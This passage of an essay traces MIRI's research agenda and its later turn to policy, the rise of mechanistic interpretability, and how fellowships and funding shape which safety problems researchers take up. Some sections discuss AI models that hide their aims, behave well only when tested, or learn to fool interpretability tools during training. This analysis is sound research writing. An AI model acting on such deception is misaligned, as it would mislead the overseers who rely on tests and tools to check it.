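These are versions of MIRI's worry that a system will pursue the goal it has instead of the goal its designers meant. Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence out of the argument because they thought talk of extreme scenarios often became speculative and imprecise. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. In Frickel and Gross's terms, they framed the movement's concern to suit people already in the field.

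They also turned it into what Fujimura calls doable problems. To prevent side effects, for instance, a designer could subtract from the robot's reward a penalty *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀), which measures how much the room's current state, *s*ₜ, differs from its starting state, *s*₀. But the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still. That is better, but standing still may be dangerous if the robot is carrying something heavy. A student could test each version in a simulated room within weeks, but could do nothing comparable with MIRI's problems.

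MIRI and the advisers disagreed about whether lessons from such robots would apply to far more capable systems. Amodei and colleagues expected the same basic problems to become more important as AI improved. Soares thought that making those systems safe required a deeper understanding of reasoning, which experiments with current systems would not provide.

The advisers were therefore judging a rival to their own approach. In their acknowledgements they thanked Dewey, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, the three people at Open Philanthropy who decided on MIRI's grant. Their opinions were not independent evidence, because the same handful of people were advising the main funder, assessing one agenda and promoting another. Their criticism could still have been right, and most of the outside reviewers were not very impressed either.

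### MIRI's changes of plan

MIRI had already announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, in May 2016. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new programme and kept most of the work secret by default. Soares was most excited by the programme's search for ways to build AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Open Philanthropy had advised nearly the opposite because it thought safety research would work best alongside the latest machine learning. The secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the results, so only MIRI could find out whether the programme was failing.

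In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left and others moved to different projects. Few research organisations admit a failure so plainly, especially one that outsiders could not have detected.

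The admission did not cover the older Agent Foundations research that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. The team doing that research stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alternatives and expected their next projects to differ from the work popular elsewhere.

MIRI made a bigger change in 2023 and announced it in January 2024. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon said that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some at MIRI expected, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than expected. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and should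 do more experimental work. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

### How long it took, and whether it was a good bet

Four years and three months after Open Philanthropy's criticism, MIRI admitted that its newer programme had failed. About seven years after the criticism, it put research second. That is slower than the correction on early AZT and faster than the closure of the Eugenics Record Office, but here it is less clear that the criticism had any effect. The reviewers' main objection was that MIRI's mathematics was unlikely to matter for deep learning. MIRI changed what it did without accepting that objection, saying instead that there was not enough time left for technical research in general.

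In comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one critic complained that MIRI's central argument had stayed the same even though deep learning had replaced the kind of AI that Yudkowsky once expected. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the argument had never depended on how people would build the system. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that advanced AI is dangerous, but a weaker defence of the research agenda, because whether a theory of ideal reasoning helps engineers depends on what they are building.

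The same employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that it had produced a lot of good research. There was a fair case for the team in 2014, because nobody knew what form advanced AI would take, hardly anyone else was studying the problem, and the work cost less than $2 million a year. MIRI seems to have contributed more by describing problems than by proving theorems about them. Campos and Schiff note that safety researchers still use concepts that MIRI and Bostrom's institute emphasised, such as corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

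The bet looked worse by 2016. Deep learning had produced striking results in image recognition, video games and Go, and experts who read MIRI's best recent papers didn't see much use for them. Yet Kitcher's argument for dividing researchers among approaches became more relevant as more people took up safety problems in machine learning. Open Philanthropy made a similar point about intellectual diversity when it explained its grant. That argument supports keeping a small team on an unpopular approach, but it gives the team little reason to move even further from the systems other people were building.

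## How interpretability became a favoured approach, 2015–2022

Chris Olah, one of the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, was already well known for his pictures of what neural networks respond to. In 2015 he had helped create DeepDream, a Google program that filled photographs with eyes and dogs' faces by exaggerating the patterns a network detected in them. Unlike MIRI's researchers, who wanted to know how an ideal AI system would reason, Olah wanted to know what existing systems were doing.

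He later led a small interpretability team at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, an AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Much of the work that drew people worried about AI risk to interpretability came from the interpretability teams at these two companies.

### Academic interpretability

Academics had been working on interpretability for much longer. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), early researchers often used models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. Large neural networks were too complicated to read, so researchers developed attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a decision. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a dog as a wolf. LIME, a method from 2016, hides different parts of the photograph and uses the changes in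 the model's answer to estimate which parts mattered. It might show that the model relied on snow in the background, but not how the model got from snow to "wolf".

Researchers who studied language models often used linear probes instead. They fed a model thousands of sentences, recorded its internal activity at each word, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the word was, for example, a noun. If the classifier worked on new sentences, the activity contained that information, but the model might not use it, since a probe only detects a correlation. By 2020 many papers had used probes to study BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

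Researchers can test what information a model uses by changing part of its internal activity and seeing whether its answer changes. Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic and later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. A researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replaces one piece of its activity with the corresponding piece from a run about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that piece carries information about the sport. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a history and survey of causal methods like this one, finds that these methods overlap heavily but not completely with mechanistic interpretability.

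The mechanistic branch had a more ambitious goal than most of this research. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this goal as a complete account of a network's computation, perhaps almost as explicit as a computer program. It also notes the branch's strong concern with safety.

### Feature visualisation and circuits

An artificial neuron takes numbers from the previous layer of a network, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In the networks described here, the neuron passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights, and nobody chooses what any particular neuron will respond to.

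Feature visualisation is a way of finding out:

1. A program starts with an image of random noise and measures how strongly it activates the neuron.
2. The program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect that activation.
3. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the activation.
4. It repeats this many times, until the image shows something that activates the neuron very strongly.

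Researchers at the University of Montreal had described the basic method in 2009. For some neurons, it produces a pattern anyone can recognise, such as a set of curves or a floppy ear, but this doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds to something else.

Olah had also founded Distill, an online journal, so that researchers could get academic credit for explaining models as well as for beating benchmark scores. In March 2020 Distill published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article in a series on "circuits". It made three claims, which it called speculative: that neural networks consist of features people can understand, such as a detector for curves; that these features connect to form circuits, which carry out recognisable steps; and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

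Their evidence came mainly from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. They had seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in the model detect curves. For example, they looked at which photographs activated the neurons most, tried artificial curves, and rotated images until one neuron's activation faded and the next one's rose. Some of these tests came from neuroscience, and neuroscientists had pointed out weaknesses in the team's earlier work. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the original, and it behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test because a wrong explanation would probably have produced a circuit that behaved differently.

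The circuits were also surprisingly easy to read. One neuron responds to cars by combining window detectors in the upper part of its field of view with wheel detectors in the lower part. Someone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if its weights change, so an explanation of the circuit can be tested and found wrong. In a post recommending the article, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger praised its specific, testable claims as something people might build a field on.

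The evidence for the claim about different networks was much weaker. The team had found curve detectors in several image models but called this evidence anecdotal. Another problem was that many neurons had no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the weight between them may represent 25 different connections.

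### From images to language

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one word in a text to another, and layers of ordinary neurons, which contain about two-thirds of its weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with no ordinary neurons and at most two layers of attention heads, compared with GPT-3's 96 layers.

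A model with no attention heads can only guess the next word from the current one. After "Barack" it might guess "Obama". An example from Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) shows what attention adds. The text "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor" should continue with "Smith", and a model with one layer of heads can manage this because it has learned to associate "Doctor" with common names. It fails if the name is "Gigamuru", which it has never seen before. A model with two layers can still get the answer:

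1. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Gigamuru" now carries a note that it followed "Doctor".
2. When the model reaches the second "Doctor", a head in the second layer searches for a word with that note.
3. The head finds "Gigamuru" and copies it to the output.

The Anthropic team called the second-layer head an induction head. In March 2022 it reported that induction heads, which it had found in a tiny model, also appear in much bigger models and seem to help them learn new tasks from examples in a text. Jacob Hilton of OpenAI pointed out that induction heads didn't explain the whole ability.

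Yonatan Belinkov, an academic at the Technion in Israel, told Quanta Magazine that he was very positive about the first paper. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard also praised it, but he had given the team detailed feedback on it and co-authored another of the team's papers later that year, so his praise is weaker evidence that outsiders accepted the work.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that most of their mathematical observations were not new. Academics had already matched attention heads to grammatical relations, and others had warned that it is misleading to treat what a head attends to as the explanation for an answer. Induction heads illustrate the warning, because the second head can't be understood without knowing what the first has done. The team made little use of the larger literature on probes, which it said it could not do justice to. It also made little progress on the ordinary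 neurons, most of which had no clear meaning.

### Superposition

The team suspected that neurons were hard to interpret because a network stores more features than it has neurons. They called this superposition. Nobody knows what the true features are in a large model, so for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data with features they had chosen.

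The simplest case has two features and room to store only one number. Suppose *A* measures how French a text is and *B* measures how much it is about chess, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network can store the difference, *h* = *A* − *B*. To recover the features, it estimates *A* as *h* and *B* as −*h*, and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Actual values of *A* and *B* | Stored number *h* | Recovered values of *A* and *B* |
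|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |

The method works perfectly unless a text is both French and about chess. If each feature appears in 5% of texts, independently of the other, only one text in 400 has both. A network that stored only *A* would get *B* wrong in one text in 20. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whenever a feature is present, storing only *A* gives an average squared error 20 times as large as storing the difference.

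The best arrangement for five features and two numbers is a pentagon. Each feature is a direction in a plane, 72 degrees from its neighbours. When one feature is fully present, it adds about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the other two. Replacing negative results with zero removes the −0.81s. Subtracting a small constant removes the 0.31s, and slightly larger weights make up for the subtraction. The network learned this arrangement when each feature was present 5% of the time. When features were present almost all the time, it represented only the two most important ones.

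This would explain why one neuron might respond to both cats and cars, which seldom appear together. It is less clear how much of the result applies to real networks, and Elhage and colleagues especially doubted that the neat geometry does.

Researchers cared about superposition because they hoped to prove things about a model's safety. If they could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that no features related to deception took part in certain circuits. They could check this neuron by neuron if each neuron had a single meaning, but superposition makes that impossible. One possible remedy was to search the network's activity for the directions that correspond to features. Neuroscientists and computer scientists already had methods for such problems, and researchers soon adapted them as sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few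 recurring features. In July 2025, Olah, Turner and Conerly's *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* still described interference between features as a central issue for anyone trying to understand a model as a whole.

The idea of superposition wasn't new either. The paper traced it to academics who had suggested that a word with several meanings might be represented as the sum of those meanings. After publication, readers pointed out more related work, which the team said it did not know well enough to review in detail.

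### How interpretability was supposed to reduce risk

None of these findings makes an AI system safer by itself. People in the field use the term "theory of impact" for an argument about how a line of research would reduce risk if it succeeded. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes four of Olah's, and Olah commented that the account was fairly accurate. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 19. Many overlap, and the main ones rest on the following premises.

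| Use of interpretability | What has to be true | Evidence by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model before release | The tools find problems reliably, and the company acts on them | OpenAI's team had tried its tools on deliberately altered models; the rest was an assumption |
| Catching a model that hides its aims | Hidden aims leave a trace that the model cannot disguise | An assumption |
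| Checking or correcting a model during training | Bad aims appear before the model can hide them, and training against a tool does not teach the model to fool it | An assumption |
| Giving alignment an empirical science | Networks have parts that people can understand, even in large models | Tested for parts of image models and small language models; an assumption for whole large models |

Olah thought auditing was the most important use of interpretability. A company that found it had trained a model to pursue the wrong goal could discard it and try again. To measure progress, his team played an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to use interpretability tools to find the change, without looking at the network's mistakes. This was a good test because the first researcher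 knew the right answer. But about a year after Hubinger's post, the alignment researcher Daniel Filan was still asking how well the auditors had done.

An audit also doesn't fix the problems it finds. If the company has no better training method, its next model may have the same problems, and a less careful competitor may release a similar model in the meantime.

Catching a deceptive model is a narrower task than a full audit, and arguably a more important one, since a model that behaves well whenever it is tested would pass any behavioural test. Nanda was optimistic because training gives a model feedback on its answers but not on how it represents its thoughts, so it would have no way to learn to disguise them. Others who discussed the list with him thought a model might learn to act out of habit, without any deceptive thoughts at the time. An honest model also needs some representation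 of deception, for example to understand a novel about a con man, so researchers would have to show how a model uses that representation. None of the work described above tried this on a model that was hiding its aims.

The same group disagreed about using interpretability tools during training, and nobody had evidence to settle the question. One proposal was to reward a model for having the right internal activity as well as the right answers. Olah and his co-authors had warned in an earlier article that this might teach the model to fool the tools, and Nanda was sceptical for the same reason. Supporters replied that a model would probably deceive clumsily before it learned to deceive well, so a tool that could catch clumsy deception might steer training away from both.

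The group gave its highest rating to a more modest argument, that alignment researchers would make faster progress if they could see why a model had given a bad answer. Interpretability might also show whether feared problems, such as models with hidden goals, were real. Partial understanding would be enough for either purpose, so this argument had the best support in 2022. The ratings mean little, however. Nanda spent between one and three hours on the list and told readers not to take them seriously.

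The more ambitious uses depended on understanding very capable models. Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they improved, because weak models lack the capacity to form clear concepts. He thought the concepts would become alien only beyond roughly human level. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to understand than AlexNet, an older and weaker image model. In his review of Hubinger's post, Filan found this argument unconvincing. He pointed out that neuroscientists still struggle to find people's concepts in the brain, even though other people understand those concepts easily. He also doubted that anyone could inspect every neuron and weight of a much larger model by hand, as Olah's team had been doing.

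Wei Dai, another commenter, asked for the earliest meaningful test of whether anyone could make a whole network human-readable. Gabriel Goh, of Olah's team, replied that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy, and that the team was making progress on this with a fairly sophisticated image model. Four months later, the team wrote in *Zoom In* that it had "only scratched the surface" of understanding a single image model.

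### Other reasons for its appeal

Many of interpretability's attractions had little to do with these arguments. Olah himself listed several in 2019. Researchers could do the work without the enormous computing power that made it hard for universities to compete with companies. Plenty of easy discoveries remained, and the work appealed to people who wanted to understand things instead of chasing benchmark scores. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists as well as machine learning researchers.

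Beginners also got a lot of help. The Anthropic team published exercises and some of its software with the 2021 paper. By February 2023 Nanda had left Anthropic and was producing resources to help the field grow, according to the podcast AXRP (2023). His *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend competition, told newcomers to watch a video, copy a notebook that ran on a free graphics chip, and choose a project from a list of 200 open problems.

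These were doable problems in Fujimura's sense, and the timing roughly fits the expectation that recruits arrive soon after the manuals and shared tools. By Wiblin's account, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers around 2020 to hundreds in 2025. But the tools can't explain why their makers were interested in the first place, and Nanda wrote guides partly because interest was growing.

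Olah's reputation helped too. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, introduced him on its podcast as someone who had spent the previous ten years as a leader of the effort to understand neural networks. A second episode, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, was about his unusual career. *Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay for people who give great weight to the distant future, centred its review of recent progress on his team's circuits work. Filan thought the public evidence for Olah's programme was not yet enough to convince readers who did not defer to the researchers optimistic about it. Olah did not encourage such deference. He said the ideas owed more to a group around Distill than to him, and that some of its members disagreed with his views on safety.

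Many people were simply curious about how neural networks worked. Olah said on the same podcast, in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that if an alien organism with these systems' abilities landed on Earth, everybody would rush to find out how it worked. Nanda's list included the question of whether interpretability needed a theory of impact, since it was hard to imagine a world where understanding AI systems would not help.

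Some researchers seem to have been enthusiastic about interpretability before they had an argument for it. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a session at a workshop for alignment researchers in the summer of 2023. Many participants were already excited about research on model internals, and the organiser wanted to help them think through what they were aiming for and why. This exercise is sensible even for people who have good reasons for their work, so it is only weak evidence that the participants lacked them. Most of the other evidence about motives comes from people who were promoting the field, and it is a better guide to what they thought would attract recruits than to what actually attracted them.

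### Whether it was a reasonable choice

Interpretability work was enjoyable, and there was also a straightforward case that it was important. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Hubinger's post that people normally build useful things by understanding how the parts work and putting them together deliberately. Olah compared machine learning to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who had only ever seen bridges built that way might not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one.

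People who feared that an advanced AI system might behave well in tests in order to mislead its evaluators had a particular reason to want a method for examining its internals. Safety doesn't always require knowing how something works. Doctors used many effective drugs long before anyone understood them, because trials showed that patients got better, and a patient's body doesn't try to mislead the doctor.

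Neural networks are also unusually good subjects for experiments. As Nanda told Wiblin, a researcher can see every number in a network, change one thing, and run it again with everything else the same, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Other people could therefore check the results. Researchers at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, and at DeepMind each repeated some of the main experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The Redwood researchers found that the results depended considerably on the type of neuron, and Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a way of storing two features that had been overlooked in the original paper. These were friendly tests, since the Anthropic team had invited the comments, and the team published them alongside the paper. It also published a correction to the 2021 paper after finding that a software bug had made one diagram understate the interaction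 between attention heads.

Olah accepted one serious downside, that understanding AI models better would probably help companies build more powerful ones. He was willing to bet that the benefits would be greater. In 2019 he thought interpretability was still so far from making models more powerful that it would help with safety first.

All this makes a good case for having some people work on interpretability, especially when only a handful did, but it doesn't show how many should have. That depended on where one more researcher would have contributed most, and neither Hubinger's account nor Nanda's list includes such a comparison between interpretability and other alignment work.

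## How careers, training and money direct people to problems

The number of alignment researchers working on interpretability resulted from thousands of small decisions rather than one overall decision. These included which students to mentor, which projects to fund and which job to mention to a friend. Members of a values-driven community make many of these decisions about one another, so their shared preferences can affect what newcomers study.

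In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro draw on work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues looked at four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

A careers adviser might suggest that a student work on AI risk, and on the forums she may meet people who already do. If forecasts convince her that dangerous AI is three years away, a ten-year project may look pointless. She may learn from papers what a respectable project looks like, and a prize could give her a reason to try a question that someone else has chosen. Ahmed and colleagues can identify these channels, but they describe a single community and do not examine parallel ones in depth. Their study therefore can't show how many people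 each channel moved or which problems those people would otherwise have chosen.

### What recruits say influenced them

In 2023, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies and staff at safety and policy organisations. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that ran the survey, says the team asked respondents to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Of 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding.

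University groups were the most common answer (25%), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Only 4% named LessWrong. No prize or forecasting project was among the common answers, so prizes and forecasting projects may recruit few people, although they could still affect what people work on after they join.

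80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey, giving the figure as "over 60%", as evidence that recruiting and training people works. The survey is some evidence of this, but Coefficient Giving was evaluating its own grants, and most of the people it asked had stayed in the field. A student who attended a university group and then became a doctor would not have been in the sample. Respondents who credited a programme might also have joined the field without it.

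80,000 Hours partly allows for this in discussing BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff and runs AI safety courses. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reckons that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would still deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. The method is sensible, but the 10% is a guess. The 1,000 is also surprisingly large compared with 80,000 Hours' estimate that the whole field had "over a thousand" full-time people in 2025, so the two figures may be based on different definitions of the field.

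A bigger limitation for studying problem selection is that the survey covered how people came to work on catastrophic risks. Someone can join the field because of a university group and choose interpretability for a different reason. Bergal also collected individual career stories. In one, a Harvard student followed a path that others had prepared. The student joined weekly discussions of existential risk in a dining hall, went to a long workshop, and then attended a bootcamp on mechanistic interpretability run by Redwood Research, which led to an internship at Redwood and eventually a job at OpenAI. In another, Marius Hobbhahn used his training to find a gap. He joined a fellowship in early 2023, concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, and founded Apollo Research to build them. Bergal chose people whose work she admired, so the stories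 aren't evidence of which outcome is more common.

### Fellowships

Hobbhahn's fellowship was MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, mainly in Berkeley. MATS influences researchers' choice of topic more directly than a careers adviser does, because each mentor already has a research agenda.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024) describes how MATS chose its mentors and scholars. MATS chose the mentors first. It considered how much each mentor's research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, whether it might open up a new approach, and what the mentor would do without MATS. The mentors then chose the scholars with their own tests. Neel Nanda, for instance, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. His trainees then took a month-long remote course that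 ended in a research sprint, and the results helped decide who continued to the main programme.

The number of MATS scholars depended on how much money the program could raise, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. In principle, then, a funder could affect the mix of topics without choosing any projects.

That winter MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants. It estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers and recognised that, at this size, it could steer the field by accident if it chose too many mentors of one kind. When the scholars presented their work, 52% of the talks were about interpretability, which filled the whole first day, and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability in particular. Drew and his co-authors thought this was too much. They planned to offer fewer places in mechanistic interpretability and more in three other areas:

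- **evaluations**, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves
- **scalable oversight**, the supervision of systems whose work people can't fully check
- **control**, which tries to prevent harm even from a system that is trying to cause it.

MATS says that its Winter 2025 cohort of about 80 fellows had a smaller proportion of interpretability and more of the other three. It could be selective because 87 prospective mentors had asked for a total of 223 places. An independent advisory board helped select the mentors. The change took about a year and is close to what Kitcher's model recommends. MATS only needed to decide that interpretability had enough people, not that working on it was a mistake.

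MATS decided whom to admit, but it was only partly responsible for the earlier mix. Many applicants and mentors already wanted to do interpretability when they arrived, and anyone who passed Nanda's test had shown some aptitude for it.

Fellowships have since grown much bigger. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. SPAR, a remote mentoring programme, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that fellowships would train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and only around 300 people for other kinds of work, although many leaders in the field say they struggle to hire organisers.

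A short fellowship also favours projects that scholars can finish in about ten weeks and that conference reviewers will recognise. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of scholars thought their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. Scholars with that concern have good reason to choose such projects, and interpretability had many of them, whether or not they addressed the most important problems.

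### Grants

Coefficient Giving supports people at almost every stage of this process. Bergal's team there gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its largest grantees include MATS, 80,000 Hours, BlueDot, many university groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The same funder may therefore have paid for the group where a student first heard about AI risk, the adviser she consulted, the fellowship she joined and the office where she met her next employer.

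Coefficient Giving may have funded the employer as well. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million. Redwood is best known for research on control, so not all of this money has gone to interpretability.

Most of these grants pay for people and organisations, and the recipients decide what to study. That leaves room for disagreement, but a mistaken view about which problems matter could still pass from the funder to the mentors and then to the fellows without anyone imposing it.

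AI companies also fund outside safety research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The company suggested several directions, including how to improve a model's defensive skills without making it equally good at attacks, and said it would consider others. But such credits are useful only to people who want to train models, so a philosopher or a lawyer would have little use for them.

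The difference between community money and company money may also be shrinking. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, according to Stan. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Anthropic had gone public by late November, when Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how badly a crash in AI companies' value would hurt safety funding. Chen suspects that, besides the companies' employees and OpenAI's foundation, the field's main individual donors are also heavily invested in AI. Donors who work at these companies may understand the technical problems unusually well, but they may also prefer research that their employers find useful. Either effect would be hard to detect from a list of grants.

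### Interpretability's share of conference papers

This effort should show up in researchers' work. Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics.

AI models sorted the papers in two stages. A cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It put unclear cases in safety or ethics, leaving the second stage to remove any that didn't belong. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. A second model then read each abstract again with more detailed instructions, scored how central safety was to the paper, and assigned one main subfield. Dropping papers in which safety was only a minor topic left 2,182.

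Of these, 761 (34.9%) were mainly about interpretability. Another 422 were about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 398 were about alignment training. Four subjects close to the community's central fears had only 28 papers between them: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk.

The yearly figures are more surprising. The subfield counts in this table follow from the percentages that Silva and Oduro give for each year.

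| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4% of all papers) |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (55.9% of safety papers) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | About 6 (18%) | About 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2020 and 2025. The 2020 figure is based on only 34 papers, so the true share could have been anywhere from about 39% to 71%, but even 39% is above the 2025 figure. From 2021 to 2024, the share was about 40%. Yet the number of interpretability papers rose about 22-fold, and their share of all papers accepted by the conferences rose from about 0.3% to 2.1%. Work on attacks, defences and training grew even faster. The number of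 papers on agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI once promoted, hardly changed. Silva and Oduro say this work "almost disappeared", which describes its share of a growing field.

### How far to trust the count

Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of papers with a model from a different developer. After weighting the sample to match the full collection, they found that the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. The models agreed on the broad subfield in 85% of cases, and on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count in 85% as well. The safety figure overstates their agreement, because most papers passed and two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.46 for the safety judgment.

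One author then judged all 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96. In the first stage, however, the author sided with the original model in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the original model had kept papers it should have dropped, which the second stage was meant to catch. Nobody checked the papers on which the two models agreed, so any mistake they both made would have gone unnoticed.

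The definitions probably matter more than these errors. Silva and Oduro counted interpretability as safety if it gave general insight into how models work, "even on toy models". A paper can therefore count even if its author is an academic who is curious about neural networks and has never thought about catastrophe. Only 2% of the interpretability papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups. Silva and Oduro put most studies that explain the decisions of a narrow system, such as one that reads medical scans, in the reliability class. They also compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap!*, which defines safety much more broadly. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that *Mind the Gap!* had labelled as safety, only 27% met their narrower definition. The 34.9% therefore depends heavily on what else counts as safety.

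The collection also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. It therefore probably misses a lot of work on evaluations, which companies often publish when they release a model. It also misses some interpretability work, since Anthropic's team published much of its best-known work on its own website. The 28 papers are good evidence that researchers rarely published on these four subjects at the main conferences, but weaker evidence that they neglected them. A paper may also be motivated by concern about deception, as Olah's and Nanda's arguments were, and still have interpretability as its main subfield.

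### Counting projects and people instead

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg looked at an earlier stage of research, collecting the projects and mentor streams that four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) had advertised and labelling each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn.

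A project can have several themes, whereas Silva and Oduro count each conference paper under one main subfield. For example, SPAR lists a project by Berkeley researchers under alignment, control and mechanistic interpretability. The project aims to detect deception and power-seeking in a model's internal activity and stop the model before it acts. It would count once under each of its three themes, so the themes' shares can add up to more than 100%. Advertised projects also take different numbers of people, and some will never produce a paper.

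*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), part of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's 2025 survey of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worked on that agenda, which uses simple tools such as linear probes on specific safety problems. The range is wide, and the names attached to the agenda include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom can have worked on it full-time. The estimate also covers only one kind of interpretability, so the share it implies, 6% or less of the thousand or more people in AI safety, badly understates interpretability as a whole.

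Even perfect counts of papers, projects and people would give different answers. A student may publish three short papers in the time that a company team of 20 spends on one long report. Papers also lag behind the work, so those from 2025 mostly reflect choices made in 2024 or earlier, while a list of projects for 2026 reflects what mentors wanted done next. The MATS talks come closest to allowing a direct comparison. Interpretability made up 52% of them in early 2024, compared with about 40% of safety papers at the main conferences between 2021 and 2024. This is consistent with the community favouring interpretability more than other safety researchers did, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one cohort of one programme, and the talks and papers were classified under different rules.

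### Did the community cause the growth?

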